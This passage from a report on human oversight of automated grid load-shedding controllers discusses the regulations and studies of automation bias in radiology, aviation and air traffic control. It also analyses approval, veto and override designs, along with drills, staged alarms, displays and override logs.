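The Act regulates the ranking itself much less. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but the Act exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. It also gives people no right to an explanation of individual decisions made with those systems, even if, for example, a household loses power under a system that fully complies with the oversight rules.

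Older European electricity law comes closer to satisfying the argument from accountability. Under a 2017 regulation on grid emergencies, transmission operators propose either a list of high-priority users or principles for choosing them, along with terms for disconnecting and reconnecting those users. The national regulator or another state-designated authority must approve the proposal, unless national law already settles the matter. A 2019 regulation requires each country's plan for electricity crises to name and justify the categories of user that deserve special protection from disconnection.

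US reliability rules focus on competence. NERC requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time desks with operators who have passed a certification exam. The rule does not cover distribution operators, although they usually choose which feeders to cut. In Louisiana, distribution staff began the cuts before transmission staff, whom the rule did cover, finished them.

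In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It says that people remain responsible for safety, and advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep a person involved in important decisions and to have a way to bypass the AI if it fails. It also advises against using large language models to make safety decisions. The guidance is not binding, and each operator decides which decisions are important enough to need a person.

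## How well human approval and override work

Laws and guidance that require human oversight rarely specify what the person should do. An operator might approve every switching action or only read a report afterwards, and these arrangements fail in different ways.

### Four forms of supervision

An operator can supervise a load-shedding controller by approving each action, vetoing it within a time limit or overriding it afterwards. These methods correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. People can also revise the ranking, weights or limits that the controller will use in the next shortage.

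Each form needs time, information, skill and a real power to refuse:

| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Enough to check the plan before the delay does harm | The plan, the alternatives and any facts the controller lacks | Judging a plan that someone else made | A workable plan to use instead |
| Veto | Enough to notice, check and object before the deadline | The same, and an alert that reaches the operator | The same, at speed | A way to stop the clock without blame for a false alarm |
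| Override | Enough to reverse the cut before the harm is permanent | What the controller did and what has happened since | Running the network by hand from an unfamiliar state | Working switches, and other load to cut |
| Rule change | Days or months between shortages | Records of many decisions and their results | Predicting how a new rule will behave in other cases | Authority over the rules |

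Approval and veto differ most when the operator is busy, for example on the telephone, and does not respond. A system that requires approval then does nothing and the shortage continues, whereas a system that allows a veto carries out its plan even if the plan is bad. Approval is therefore safer when a bad plan would do more harm than a delay, and veto is safer when the delay would do more harm.

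The power to reject a plan is often weak, because whoever rejects it has to produce another, possibly with 30 minutes left, as Entergy had in Louisiana. Reversing a cut is no easier. An operator who restores the 8 MW housing area during a shortage has to disconnect something else. Underfrequency relays act before anyone could approve, veto or usefully override them, so people can control them only by changing their rules beforehand.

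### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make its human operators more important and less able to do their job. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate.
2. Operators keep the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
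3. To take over well, operators need practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and they get both from doing the routine work.
4. Automation has removed the routine work.

Operators therefore get the hardest cases with the least preparation. Bainbridge added that people are poor at watching a process in which little happens. She also argued that operators may have no good way to tell when a computer's decision is wrong if the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than they do.

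The argument about lost practice applies more to air traffic control than to load shedding. Controllers separate aircraft all day, so they have a lot of practice to lose. Many grid operators have never ordered load shedding, so automating it would take away little practice. They could, however, lose their everyday familiarity with the network if software also took over routine switching. More capable automation does not remove the problem, because the cases it leaves to people become rarer and probably harder.

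### Taking over after a failure

Experiments broadly support Bainbridge. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that people's workload fell and their routine performance improved as automation took on more of a task. But they also understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

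Griffiths and colleagues had 204 students control simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students who worked with the highlights resolved these missed conflicts faster than those whose automation normally resolved conflicts for them.

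Students in both groups also caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported more workload or fatigue than usual. They caught more when they reported more trust than usual, but in an earlier study by the same team, rising trust made people slower. Software that monitors operators' reported trust for signs of trouble would therefore be premature.

A conflict went unresolved about every 15 minutes, which gave the students good reason to keep watching. A load-shedding controller might go years without a serious error, so its operators would have much less reason to stay alert.

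Evidence from professionals is scarcer. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports brain recordings from 20 professional air traffic controllers in Toulouse, 17 of whom provided usable data. Each controller handled busy simulated traffic for eight minutes with advanced automation, eight with today's tools, and eight with a faulty version of the advanced automation. One fault was that the conflict solver marked aircraft as dealt with but left them in conflict. The team used the recordings to estimate workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort, and found more links among these five measures when controllers performed well.

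The experiment shows little about how well controllers take over. The faulty phase always came last, so any effect of the faults is mixed up with tiredness. The measure of performance did not count missed conflicts either:

performance = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) × (1 / response time)

The response time is how long the controller took to answer an on-screen question about how well they were managing the traffic. If an expert rates a controller at 4, a self-rating of 2 gives the controller twice the score that a self-rating of 4 would.

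### How often people follow wrong advice

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the automation has raised no alarm (an error of omission). Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

The most striking results come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

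| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping, so the figures overstate the harm from wrong ones. Still, the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

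Other experiments found much smaller effects. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both overall and among students, so the advice would help on balance unless it was wrong more than half the time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in at most 9 per cent of cases. In both studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may partly explain the smaller effects.

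Motivation seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker bias than the other six, many of which paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. This is encouraging for control rooms, although Dratsch's radiologists were also experts working in their own field.

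Interfaces can make the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A control-room screen that lets operators accept a plan with one click but requires a written reason for refusing it would probably have a similar effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure, but the air traffic controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted more advice when traffic was heavy.

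### What airline pilots did with recommendations

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied a decision much like choosing feeders. They put 32 professional pilots through three simulated emergencies in which each pilot had to choose another airport. Four groups of eight used different versions of a planning tool:

- The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, distance and the fuel that would remain on arrival.
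- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as the best.
- The continuous version never recommended an airport. It highlighted possible problems at each one, such as strong crosswinds, during normal flight as well as in the emergency.
- The combined version showed highlights in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a weighted sum of scores that the researchers had tuned by hand. In the third emergency, the weighted sum left out something important. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up, and the tool took no account of traffic. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering this:

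| Version | Pilots who overlooked traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

The researchers had told all the pilots that the tool ignored anything missing from its table, so a general warning was not enough.

These numbers are uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. The recommendation group was six times as likely as the plain group to overlook traffic, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.02, which would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after a strict correction for three comparisons. The other two versions did not differ reliably from the plain one.

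Some pilots started with the recommended airport and looked for reasons to reject it. Others made up their own minds and used the recommendation as a second opinion, or turned to it only when they disliked their own options. In the recommendation group, three pilots ignored the tool's suggestions for Hamburg and thought the problem through themselves. Two of these three were the only pilots in the group who avoided Hanover because of traffic.

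A few pilots adjusted the tool's criteria to see whether its advice would change. Some relaxed a criterion until the tool recommended the airport they already preferred and took this as confirmation, but a recommendation obtained this way is not an independent check. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his preferred airport and reconsidered his choice, which is a better use of the feature.

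Zhang and colleagues argue that support should follow the pilot's own reasoning, from the facts to the options and then to a decision. A recommendation encourages people to start with an answer and work backwards. The second emergency, when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, is the clearest case for their view. Pilots with the continuous or combined version had often decided during normal flight where they would go in an emergency. With the combined version, the recommendation then confirmed their plan, and they decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots who had only recommendations, though the interval for this difference (−6 to 170 seconds) includes zero.

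Preparation helped less in the other two emergencies. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had flown further. In the Hamburg case, they had prepared for a quick landing but needed an airport near their destination. The tool's highlights could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots leaned towards Hanover even though they considered the wetness harmless.

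Short vetoes may not give people enough time to form their own opinion. After the engine failure, pilots with the plain version took 119 seconds longer on average to decide than those with the combined version, so deciding on their own must have taken them about two minutes or more. A 60-second veto would have expired before most of them had formed an opinion.

### What approval is worth when the operator cannot judge the plan

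*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a grid assistant that, in tests, required operator approval for state-changing actions. Whether such a requirement protects anyone depends on how well the operator can tell a bad plan from a good one.

Let q be the share of plans that are bad, d the share of bad plans that operators refuse, and f the share of good plans that they refuse by mistake. If refusing a bad plan avoids a harm H and refusing a good one causes a harm h, then

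benefit per plan = q × d × H − (1 − q) × f × h

Suppose 2 per cent of plans are bad, operators refuse 5 per cent of the good ones, H is 100 and h is 10. If operators catch half of the bad plans, the benefit is 1.00 − 0.49 = 0.51. If they catch a tenth, the benefit is 0.20 − 0.49 = −0.29, so the approval step does more harm than good, even before counting the delay. They have to catch about a quarter to break even. If operators approve everything, the step provides no benefit, but the utility can still claim that a person made the decision.

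The value of d also depends on the kind of mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an air traffic example in which the AI may lack information that the controller has, including the controller's preferences. Approval is most useful in cases like this. In the earlier network, where the factory's feeder also supplies a gas compressor, "cut the factory, 5 MW" looks like a sensible response to a 4 MW shortage. An operator who does not know about the compressor has no reason to refuse it, so d is zero for that mistake. The Texas utilities that cut power to gas sites in 2021 did not know what those feeders supplied, so asking their staff to approve the same cuts would not have helped.

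Even experts can struggle to judge a plan from its results alone. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two programs from the think-aloud study, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, against the standards for new trainees at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. Each program handled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors graded its safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor decided whether each was satisfactory.

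In January 2025 Hawk failed in all four areas and Falcon passed only in coordination. The assessor explained the failures in comments. Hawk's developers changed its rules, and in August Hawk passed in every area except safety.

Both programs failed on safety even though they kept all the aircraft far enough apart. Trainees must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. The assessor noted that Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction. Load-shedding plans can have the same weakness. If a controller puts a hospital on its generator and intends to reconnect it before the fuel runs out, the plan is safe only while the controller keeps working. An operator who sees that the hospital has power would not notice the problem.

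A utility could test its controller the same way, by having experienced operators grade it on simulated shortages that its developers have not seen. It would need several graders, because their scores can differ. In a separate check, at least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs by programs and human trainees, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructors agreed about as closely on the programs as on the trainees. They could watch a whole exercise and write a report, whereas an operator may have only a minute to approve a plan during a shortage.

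### Practice and staged alarms

Practice is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's argument. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that UK air traffic controllers work safely with tools that are not completely dependable. They know from daily use and from talking to colleagues when each tool goes wrong and how to work around it. Grid operators cannot learn this way about a load-shedding controller they seldom use, so they need to practice with simulated shortages.

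Some of the plans in a drill should be wrong. If the software is right every time, operators learn to agree with it, as the radiologists did from the first ten suggestions. Planted mistakes also let the utility estimate d. If operators refuse 10 of 20 faulty plans, the true rate is probably between 27 and 73 per cent. That range is imprecise but much better than assuming they would notice. The estimate is likely to be optimistic, because people check more carefully when they know they are in a drill. Operators should also run some shortages without the software, since they may have to do so when it fails.

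Practice does not give operators more time in a real emergency. Staged alarms can, when a shortage builds up slowly. North American grid operators already declare energy emergencies at three levels, the highest of which means that load shedding has started or is imminent. A utility could attach a task to each stage:

1. When forecasts show a possible shortage, operators check the protected list and look at two or three plans.
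2. When reserves run low, they choose a provisional plan and note what would change their minds.
3. When the order to shed load arrives, the controller shows its own plan, and operators compare it with theirs.

By the last stage, the operators have already formed a view, as the pilots had before the medical emergency. This method is limited because people may prepare for the wrong emergency, as the Hamburg case shows. Early alarms must also require little action from operators. If the first stage occurs 20 times a year and load shedding follows once in five years, 99 of every 100 alarms end without load shedding, and operators will soon stop treating them as urgent.

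Additional alarms might also be unwelcome to operators who already have too many tools. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential because a more volatile power system needs more active balancing. But they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience of too many tools and outdated systems made them hesitant. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. Even if it were random, a concern that none of the 15 mentioned could still be shared by up to 18 per cent of all operators.

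### Displays that name the priority at stake

A display can supply information that operators need but do not have. Compare two ways of presenting the same plan in a 7 MW shortage:

- "Open feeder 3. Load cut: 8 MW."
- "Cut the housing to keep the hospital and the water pumps on. The homes have already been off for two hours, and it is −12°C outside. Alternative: cut the pumps and the factory. The tanks hold 90 minutes of water."

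The second version lets an operator see whose loss the controller is accepting and disagree with it, while the first shows only whether the cut is large enough. More than half of the pilots asked what the tool's figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach, while only a few asked how it weighted its criteria.

Naming the recorded priorities does not reveal a missing one. The second version would still look complete if nobody had recorded the gas compressor. Colours and wording themselves also influence decisions, as the red marks on the wet runways did. A utility should therefore test a display by showing operators plans that contain errors and seeing whether they notice.

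Hiding the recommendation until operators have made a provisional choice may protect them better. One pilot compared this to a captain who avoids stating a preference first, so that the first officer will speak freely. Zhang and colleagues note that such delays reduced overreliance in earlier experiments but that people disliked them. A delay takes time, so it suits planned rotations much better than decisions with a 30-minute deadline.

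### Override logs

Practice, alarms and displays all help operators to catch a bad plan. A log of overrides can help engineers to stop the controller from producing the same bad plan again. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, advises hospitals to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and to document overrides. For load shedding, the log might look like this:

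| Operator's first choice | Controller's plan | Final decision | Operator's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Pumps and factory | Housing | Water tanks nearly empty |
| Pumps and factory | Housing | Housing | None given |
| Housing | Housing | Housing | None needed |
| Not recorded | Housing | Housing | None given |

The first line suggests a missing condition, because the controller did not allow for the water level. In the second, the operator gave way, and someone should check whether the change was an improvement. The third is good evidence that the operator and the controller agree. The last is weak evidence, because the operator may have approved the plan without checking it. If a log were full of lines like the last, an engineer who counted every approval as agreement would conclude that the controller's priorities were right.

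Having to record a reason should not make it harder for operators to refuse. They could override with one click and explain after the emergency, although their explanation will be less reliable the longer they wait.

If several operators override the controller for the same reason, the rules probably lack something. Engineers can then draft a change and rerun past shortages with it to see what else it would alter. This check is worth doing because AEMO had to adjust its penalties in Western Australia three times in five weeks. A change to who is protected also needs approval from the body responsible for the ranking. Operators can only override plans that they see and understand, so the log won't include mistakes like the gas-compressor one. The utility has to look for those by tracing what went wrong after each event.

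Many utilities may not yet be able to keep such records. In October, Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) cited an expert as saying that most utilities would be unable to retrace what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgement, but regulators also lack information. Utility Dive's *New York audits utility AI use* (2026) reports that New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities in September to list all their uses of AI and disclose their procedures, because the extent of that use "remains unclear".

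For each load-shedding decision, a utility would need to keep the measurements the controller received, the version of the rules it applied, the plans it considered and a copy of the screen the operator saw. Without that copy, an investigator could not tell whether an operator who approved a bad plan had overlooked a warning or had never been shown one.
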